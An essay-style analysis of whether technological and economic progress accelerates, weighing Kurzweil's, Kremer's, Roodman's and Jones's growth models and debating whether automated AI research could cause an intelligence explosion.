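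Armstrong also considered weaker demand for computers and didn't think it would clearly break the trend. Jones's equation shows how it could. If chip research had stayed at its 1971 level, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, density would have risen about 800-fold in forty years instead of about a millionfold, and by the end it would have been doubling every seven or eight years. These figures are only as reliable as the equation. But research could have stayed at that level without a disaster like an asteroid strike, if chips had remained a small business selling mainly to the armed forces, with no growing market to pay for more researchers.

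## Has the rate of progress itself been rising steadily?

On most measures, the rate of progress has not been rising steadily. World population and output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, though perhaps in a few jumps, until that acceleration ended around 1960. American income per person has grown at about the same rate for 150 years. Progress in computing did speed up over the twentieth century, though unevenly, and Kurzweil argues mathematically that it should keep speeding up.

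### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain new knowledge at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the knowledge gained per year. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

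dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W

Knowledge therefore grows by the same percentage every year, and so does computing power. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no acceleration.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃ × e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂ × N × V = c₁c₂N × W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it rises and falls in proportion to resources. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which makes W a double exponential.

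In this model, computing can keep accelerating only if the economy keeps supplying more resources, which contradicts the claim that technological progress is independent of economic conditions. Kurzweil's last equation matches Jones's equation for the case where progress never gets harder, so even a temporary cut in resources leaves computing power permanently below its old path. It does not return to that path, as Kurzweil says the economy does.

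The equations also predict far more acceleration than occurred. On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century, the doubling time fell from 4.1 years to 1.2, so the growth rate rose 3.4-fold. The equations match this only if resources also rose 3.4-fold. But in 1900 computing was a small trade in adding machines and tabulators, and in 2005 Kurzweil put the resources for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. If resources grew even a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000, the equations imply that computing power was doubling every day and a half by the end of the century.

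Assuming that progress gets harder, as Jones does for chips, avoids this problem. But the growth rate then no longer rises, because exponentially growing resources produce only steady growth.

Kurzweil has a second derivation that doesn't need growing resources. He argues that the value of a network such as the internet is proportional to n × log(n), where n is the number of users, and adds a term of the same form to the growth of knowledge:

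dW/dt = W + W × ln(W)

This also gives a double exponential. But he offers little reason why knowledge should behave like the value of a network, except that the result matches the pattern he sees in the data. Few computers were connected before the 1970s, so a network of machines can't explain any earlier acceleration. Even the internet grew because people could afford to buy computers and connect them.

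### A million years of population

Economists have found evidence of a similar feedback in the much longer history of population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer also assumes that better technology in poor societies soon raises population rather than incomes. More people then produce more inventions, which support still more people.

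This model predicts that the population's growth rate will be proportional to its size. The table shows some of the growth rates Kremer gives, with the doubling times they imply.

| Period | Yearly growth of world population | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1900–1920 | 0.8% | 83 years |
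| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980–1990 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Economists call this pattern hyperbolic growth. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and 125. The total never exceeds 2,000 years, however many doublings are added, so population would become infinite by then. The trend has to break down before that, as does the accelerating curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing.

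Kremer also tested the idea on regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people make more inventions, the largest region should have advanced fastest. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang. This is also their order by land area. The probability of the two orders matching by chance is 1 in 24.

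Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, including in their soils, animals and climates. The model also predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, while Kremer's own estimate is 0.36. Still, the comparison is a problem for the view that progress accelerates by itself as time passes, because the same 11,500 years passed in Tasmania as in Eurasia. Kremer considered a model in which technology's growth rate rises independently of population, and rejected it partly because it doesn't explain why larger regions were ahead.

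Population is a reasonable measure of technology only if Malthus was right about poor societies. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) found evidence that he was. Before 1500, countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the measure. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, points out that living standards hardly rose for thousands of years, even though technology improved and population grew, and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries. Progress measured by population sped up gradually over a very long period, while incomes showed almost no progress until the Industrial Revolution.

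### A few jumps or one smooth curve?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, set out the series of jumps in growth that Armstrong later criticized. In his model, world output grows at a roughly constant rate between jumps. His preferred version has output doubling about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, but it has more parameters to adjust.

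He suggests that each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output was doubling only about once a century. Such a sector hardly affects total output until it becomes a large part of it.

Hanson calculates that if the next jump is like the earlier ones, the world economy will start doubling every one to three weeks, probably within a century. He is extrapolating from two or three jumps, so this is closer to an illustration than a forecast. His preferred model has also done poorly since he published it. It puts the middle of the industrial transition in 2020, when output should have been growing by nearly 6 percent a year. The figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) show that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth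 rate of less than 4 percent a year.

Roodman, an economist then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

Growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

The constant s sets the scale. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model for population. Any B above 0 leads to infinite output at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

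He also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. These shocks can shift the timing by thousands of years. Of twenty simulated histories that began in 10,000 BC, one reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while some had not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The range is calculated as if the model has the right form, so it understates the uncertainty.

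Roodman's tests give good reasons to doubt the form. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was as high as the top 5 percent of the simulated paths. Growth was again unexpectedly fast up to 1870 and 1913, and unexpectedly slow at all four dates since 1990. If the model were right, the errors should not have clustered this way. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century probably broke with the past. He treats the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, not as a literal prediction.

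Earlier hyperbolic forecasts have been inaccurate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date is weeks away, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Hanson's hyperbolic curve reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's date is later still, as one would expect if growth stopped accelerating and forecasters kept fitting accelerating curves to it.

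### How good are the early figures?

The evidence from Kremer, Hanson and Roodman is less independent than it seems. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so DeLong (1998) constructed the series Hanson used by combining population estimates, largely the same ones as Kremer's, with guesses about income. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard estimate of what a person needs to survive. For the period before about 1800, all three are mainly modelling population, so an error in the population estimates would affect all of them.

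Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined these data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of the early figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the data at least as well.

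In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he adds that he estimated the exponent B from population data ending in 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the early data alone can't rule out ordinary exponential growth, even before accounting for their poor quality.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that comparing two long periods is a better test than comparing many short ones. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. Kremer's population figures show only about a 42-fold rise over that earlier period. This seems to prove that growth had sped up long before industry. But Christiano accepted that the result depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. If the economy only doubled between AD 1 and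 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which isn't so implausible. An error in that estimate could therefore create most of the apparent acceleration.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on whether B is 1, even though any B above zero gives accelerating growth. But he was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all of these episodes are in the past.

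Neither side of this dispute supports Kurzweil's claim of a steady acceleration that continues whatever people do. If Garfinkel or Hanson is right, the rate of progress has been roughly constant most of the time, with one or a few jumps, rather than rising steadily. If Kremer is right, the rate did rise steadily, but it did so because the number of potential inventors kept growing.

### The end of the acceleration around 1960

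World population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. According to Roodman, the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time he wrote. Wars and epidemics had interrupted growth before, but Kremer thought this slowdown was different because it came from rising incomes. Once people become rich enough, they tend to have fewer children.

This breaks the feedback behind the older acceleration. When a farming society grew more food, its population grew, and some of the additional people invented things. Higher output in a modern society mostly makes people richer instead. The society can move more of them into research, but only up to a point. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that standard theories of research, together with this change in family size, explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and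 the steady growth of modern times.

Slower population growth explains the world total better than it explains the leading economies. American income per person grew a steady 2 percent a year even between the 1870s and 1960, when world population growth was still speeding up. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson, like Jones, attributes this to ideas getting harder to find.

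The steady 2 percent annual growth in American incomes is also a strong argument against the idea that faster progress in computing must speed up progress in general. Over the twentieth century, computing went from improving slowly to doubling every year or two, while incomes kept doubling about every 35 years.

Gordon thinks technological progress has slowed. By his figures, American TFP grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but about 0.6 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. In his view, electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of life, while computers have mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. TFP doesn't count some of what people gain from free digital services, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. But measured growth fell by two-thirds, so the uncounted gains would have to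 be very large for progress to have sped up.

World output has held up better than TFP, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up. A factory in Shenzhen that installs machines already common in Osaka raises world output without advancing the best available technology. Roodman points out that this source of growth will eventually run out.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. The recent record deserves more weight on whether progress is accelerating now, because its data are much better and the main cause of the earlier acceleration no longer operates. But the recent record doesn't rule out a new cause of acceleration.

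### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Computing itself could become a new cause of faster growth if it made up a large enough part of the economy. If computing improves by 50 percent a year and accounts for 2 percent of the economy, it adds about one percentage point to yearly growth. If it accounted for half the economy, it would add 25 points.

Computing's share of spending depends on how well it can replace other things. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using it in place of workers, buildings and vehicles, they may spend a growing share of their money on it even as its price falls. If they still need a driver and a lorry for every delivery, they will spend less and less on computing as it gets cheaper, and the need for drivers and lorries will limit growth.

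In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus identified what economists should see if the first case were true and growth were about to take off. Productivity and wages should be rising faster and faster, capital should be earning a growing share of income, and information equipment should be making up a growing share of capital. Most of these tests failed, including the important one for faster productivity growth. Both shares were rising as predicted, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels needed.

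Nordhaus's tests are a better guide to the wider economy than a chart of computing because they measure whether faster computing is speeding up everything else. But they can detect a change only after it begins to affect national statistics. His data also predate the recent surge in AI spending, so they are weak evidence of whether the share of information equipment is still rising as slowly as before.

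### Patents and lists of milestones

Patent counts are an unreliable measure of the pace of invention, though they seem more direct, because they also depend on the law and on who applies. The United States granted about 25,000 patents in 1900, 45,000 in 1930, 62,000 in 1980 and over 350,000 in 2019. The number grew by about 2 percent a year until 1930, 0.6 percent a year until 1980 and 4.6 percent a year after that. Few historians would conclude that invention nearly stalled between 1930 and 1980, when engineers developed the jet engine, the transistor and the communications satellite. Much of the later growth came from changes in law. In 1982, Congress created an appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders, and courts later allowed many more patents on software. Foreign companies also began to apply in much larger numbers.

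Lists of great inventions are even less reliable, because whoever compiles them chooses what to include. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, uses such a list to argue that progress has slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, mainly in information technology. A reader replied with a list of dozens of changes since 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows how fast technology was improving, because there is no agreed way to weigh the pacemaker against electric light. Nordmann has a stronger objection to using economic growth as a measure of technology, since economies also grow by opening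 new markets and dividing up work more finely.

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration outside computing is also a list. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he took major events from the origin of life to the personal computer and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line that leads to the present.

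People tend to remember recent events in more detail, and this alone can produce such a line. Suppose a historian picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to speed up tenfold at each step. Kurzweil tried to guard against bias by combining fifteen lists from different authors. This removes individual preferences but not a bias towards recent events that all the authors share because they wrote in modern times. A scholar in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have drawn the same straight line and found that history was speeding up towards 1500.

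## Would a steady trend imply an intelligence explosion?

A steady trend in computing does not imply an intelligence explosion, and a trend that depended only on the passage of time would rule one out. The argument for an explosion assumes that progress depends on whoever does the research. If so, machines that do research could speed up progress. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder and how long each round takes.

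Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out the conflict in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He divided views of the technological "singularity" into three schools. Accelerating Change, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. The Event Horizon, Vernor Vinge's idea, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than ours exist, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. The Intelligence Explosion, the view of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that such minds would improve themselves, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

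The strong versions of these views conflict, although the mild versions support one another. A forecaster who extends today's computing curve to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines will not speed up the research that produces the curve.

### Calendar time or thinking time?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes putting this objection to Kurzweil in person. Kurzweil had a graph with a single trend line on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the line past the point where minds had a billion times as much computing power as ours. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better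 at improving them.

Kurzweil gave this answer off the cuff in 2001 and may have changed his mind since. But his answer requires a remarkable coincidence. The difficulty of improving chips would have to start rising much faster than before in the same years that machines took over the research, and by just enough to keep the trend line straight.

Taking the independence claim literally removes the need for the coincidence but creates a different problem. If chips double in density every two years however many people work on them, neither dismissing half of the engineers nor adding a million machine engineers that work around the clock would change the pace. The same chart can't be evidence both that nothing affects the pace of computing and that computing is about to speed itself up.

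The pace of progress could depend on the amount of thinking done and still be unaffected by slumps and wars, if slumps hardly reduce the amount of research. Some evidence fits this. Large American companies kept hiring scientists during the Depression, and companies cut their research budgets only slightly after 2008. But in that case computing kept improving at a steady pace because research continued, and a slump or a law that cut research deeply would slow it down. The independence claim would then hold only as a description of past slumps.

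Alternatively, progress could depend on how fast researchers think and hardly at all on how many there are. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* notes that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. In Jones's equation, λ reflects how much effort is lost to duplicated work. If λ were 0.1, halving the number of researchers would slow progress by only 7 percent, too little to notice on a long chart. But researchers who each thought ten times as fast could still do ten years' work in one.

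This version is at least consistent, but such a low λ is hard to reconcile with how strongly inventors responded when energy prices, the cotton blockade and wartime contracts drew more people and money into a field. A low λ would also remove one of the main advantages of machine researchers, that a company can run many copies of a good one. With λ at 0.1, a million copies would work only about four times as fast as one.

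### Researchers who run on their own chips

The usual argument for an explosion starts from the fact that human brains stayed the same while computers became millions of times faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that the record therefore fits equally well with computing power doubling every eighteen months of calendar time or every eighteen months of researchers' thinking time. For human researchers, the two pass at the same rate, so past data can't distinguish them, just as data from a period of smooth production growth can't distinguish Moore's law from Wright's. The two would differ only if the researchers were themselves programs running on the chips they design.

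Engineers already use computers to design chips, but Yudkowsky doubted that this feedback was strong. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, the doubling time for chips would rise from eighteen months to nineteen, and that if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, it would fall to seventeen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 machines, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Intel.

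Engineers who *ran* on the chips would be 64 times as fast after six doublings in chip speed, so a technical problem that would delay human engineers by ten years would delay them by about two months.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had already put the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the number of computer scientists stays the same. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, money spent on machines makes the community larger:

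dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

c is the size of the computer science community and x is the computing power a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, and k is 0.173, which makes the price of computing halve every four years when c is 1. In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. As a result, c goes to infinity at a finite date.

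Even in the original model of the explosion, that date depends on an economic condition, the budget. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He acknowledged that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies nobody had discovered yet.

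A simpler version leaves out the money. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as follows. Computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers run on the new chips as soon as they are ready. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

As in Kremer's population model, the total time for all the doublings never passes a fixed limit, which here is four years. Ten doublings would take human engineers twenty years, but here they take slightly less than four, and the tenth takes about a day and a half.

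No factory can build a new generation of chips in a day and a half, and nobody in this debate takes the series literally. Yudkowsky gives a version that starts at 18 months and ends at 36, and says we can doubt the numbers and still expect research to go much faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the 2008 essay, called its model "extremely stark" because it leaves out things that even simple growth models include, such as the growing number of human researchers.

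### What the steady trend cost

Human brains may not have changed, but Bloom and Jones's team found that it took far more researchers to keep chips improving at the same pace. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) as evidence that AI's self-improvement would soon slow down.

He compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier, however good the anglers are. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, but growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent. Even a modest decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round of research were 10 percent less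 productive than the last, the twenty-first would be about 12 percent as productive as the first.

Thorstad also wants stronger evidence because the hypothesis predicts such extreme growth. He discusses a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Evidence that progress was fast for a while can't support this, since many fast-growing things later level off. He makes the same complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued partly from the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. That difference is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

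The AI researcher François Chollet had made a similar argument more bluntly in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), where he argued that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the resources going into it grow exponentially. He simulated a field with a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and choose the discoveries that achieve the most. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet argued that an AI that kept improving itself under such conditions would eventually stagnate unless someone gave it exponentially growing computing power.

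The simulation doesn't support much of this. A field with only a hundred discoveries has to run out of them, and Chollet agreed that the result would be different if the supply were unlimited. The contributions also don't fall exponentially as he said, because they fell by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, and an exponential fall would be by the same proportion each time. He acknowledged that he had no data, and his claim that physics advanced no faster after 1940 than before is an impression, although the productivity statistics are consistent with it.

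Thorstad's point about the pond, that problems get harder as the easy ones are solved, is harder to answer, and even defenders of the explosion accept it. But whether research slows down depends on how fast the problems get harder and how fast the research workforce grows. In Chollet's model, an AI's discoveries speed up its work only up to a limit, but outside the model, better chips and software could keep increasing the number and speed of machine researchers. The chip record is encouraging for believers in an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold, while chip density rose about two-millionfold. If chips had supplied the researchers, there would have been far more of them than the work required.

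### Machine labour in Jones's equation

Jones's equation can weigh the two effects against each other. It sets the growth rate of technology at δ × L^λ × A^(−β), where a higher β means that progress gets harder faster. Ord explains how economists adapt it to AI. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, which sets how many machine researchers a given computer can run. Research input is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A:

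L = C × A

Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Now the growth rate depends on A. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though the machines keep getting better. The returns ratio, λ divided by β, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once, and an explosion requires this ratio to be above 1.

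The table shows how long successive doublings take for different ratios if λ is 1, the amount of computing is fixed and the first doubling takes two years.

| Returns ratio | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 14 months | 8 months | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 2 years | 21 months | 19 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1/3 | 2 years | 8 years | 32 years | over 500,000 years |

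Jones estimates β at about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole American economy, which gives ratios of about 5 and about a third. AI would be far above the threshold by the chip estimate and far below it by the economy-wide one. Even a ratio above 1 needn't mean sudden change. In the row for 1.2, progress becomes about three times as fast over ten doublings.

Yudkowsky argued that if chips got harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress. He assumed a constant research effort, but the exponential growth came from hiring more people. In Jones's equation, a constant number of human researchers can't produce exponential progress if β is above zero. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, technology grows as the fifth power of time, which is slower than exponential.

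But an explosion doesn't require exponential progress from a fixed group of people. Hans Moravec, as Ord recounts, found that if researchers ran on the computers they were improving, computing speed would reach infinity even if it improved only with the square of research time, though linear improvement would not be enough. Jones's equation with λ at 1 puts the same threshold at β = 1, where a fixed group makes linear progress, and progress is faster when β is lower. Thorstad and Chollet are right that growing research input sustained the steady trend, but this doesn't rule out an explosion.

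Neither ratio can be applied directly to AI. The count of chip researchers leaves out work in other fields, such as optics and chemistry, that contributed to progress in chips. This matters only if the contribution was large. If other fields produced half the gain, the ratio for chip research itself would still be about 2.5, and it would fall to 1 only if they produced four-fifths. A bigger problem is that denser chips don't add AI researchers until somebody builds factories, data centres and power stations.

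The figure for the whole economy is an average across farming, medicine, transport and many other fields. The ratio could be high in one field even if that average is low, so we need evidence about AI software itself.

### Can software improve fast enough by itself?

Recent arguments concentrate on software because improving it doesn't require a new factory. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI took over all the research that people now do to improve AI, while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

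Eth and Davidson measure software progress mainly by how much computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the computing power needed for training has halved about every eight months (uncertainty range 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a model of equal quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of this. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running, which means that efficiency quadruples every year.

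| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Running image recognition, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training programs to play Go | 4 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months |

Research effort would have had to quadruple every year too for the returns ratio to be as low as 1. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. If so, the ratio is above 1, and fully automated research could produce far better AI within months on the same hardware.

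These estimates come from a fast-moving field over a short period. Over several decades, nearly half of all families of algorithms hardly became more efficient on large problems, and only about a quarter improved as fast as AI software has. Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities, which are harder to measure and may matter more.

The main dispute is about experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A thousand machine researchers may have to wait for the same chips. In an invented example, software efficiency quadruples every year while the number of researchers grows by 50 percent. Counting only researchers, the returns ratio is about 3.4. If the computing used for experiments also quadruples every year, and matters as much as the researchers, total research input grows much faster and the ratio is only about 1.5.

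In a software-only explosion, the supply of chips stops growing. If better software adds researchers but doesn't help with experiments, only half of the research input grows. The effective ratio then drops to about 0.8, and progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. If this continues at the same pace, both halves of the input grow and the ratio in the example returns to 1.5. This seems right for ideas that researchers can test on small models. It's less convincing for ideas whose value only becomes clear on the largest models, because companies have usually used efficiency gains to build larger models. So the dispute depends on how often small experiments can replace large ones, which we can't learn by counting researchers.

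Thorstad raises a more general version of the problem, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. That would prevent growth from accelerating forever, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be enormous.

Holding hardware constant may also make the forecast too cautious. Companies would probably keep buying chips, and AI could help design better ones. But the pace would then depend on money and construction again, so a recession, an electricity shortage or an export ban could slow it.

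### The time it takes to go around the loop

Eth and Davidson's second obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Ord argues that such delays matter much more than most mathematical models imply. In equations like Jones's, every small improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but a better AI can't help build its successor until it exists. He calls the time one round of this loop takes the "generation time".

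If the generation time is fixed, nothing can become infinite by any particular date. A six-month loop allows twenty rounds in ten years, and each round adds a finite amount. Suppose a system's ability starts at 2 and is squared in every round, giving 4, 16, 256 and so on. After twenty rounds it will be a finite number with more than 300,000 digits.

Infinite growth in a finite time needs infinitely many rounds, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If successive rounds take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into four years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the tenth ends after 2.9 years and the millionth after 14.4, but the total time eventually exceeds any limit. Growth then can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round achieves. When the rounds shrink quickly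 enough, each one needs to add only a single unit for growth to become infinite in a finite time.

In practice, there is probably a limit to how short the loop can get. The table shows how such a limit changes Solomonoff's simplified series. In the third case, the first doubling takes eighteen months of research and six months of factory work, and only the research speeds up as the chips do.

| Doublings completed | Calendar time only | Everything speeds up | Factory work stays at six months |
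|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 3 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 20 years | just under 4 years | 8 years |
| 20 | 40 years | just under 4 years | 13 years |

With the factory delay, progress speeds up for a few years and then settles at one doubling every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth at four times the old pace. Ord finds a similar course plausible for AI. Growth would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as machines take over, become steady again when the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as the room for improvement runs out.

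His estimates for different loops range from decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for improving a model's main training, to as little as seconds for rewriting the software tools around a finished model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones keep going.

Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to explain what a self-sustaining process is. It also shows how much the generation time can matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late, as the fragments of the split atoms decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to sustain the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled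 every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast. The operators understood this difference and shut the reaction down safely after 28 minutes.

We can't tell from a limited run of data whether growth is heading for infinity. Successive AI systems might take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to build. If the halving continued, infinitely many systems would arrive within four years of the start. If 1.5 months turned out to be the minimum, growth would become steady. The first five figures are the same in both cases, so they don't show which will happen. Someone who understands why the time was falling could make a better guess.

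Rising growth rates don't necessarily imply an intelligence explosion either. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity at a finite date. Ord still thinks a measured returns ratio above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times as well.

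His argument concerns only the most extreme kind of growth, so it is little reason to worry less about other kinds. If machines made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### What chess ratings measure

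Whether AI is improving exponentially or in a straight line also depends on how we measure intelligence. The computer scientist Ed Felten raised this problem in January 2018 in a series of posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. In the first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially, but Kremer showed that world population did so for much of its history.

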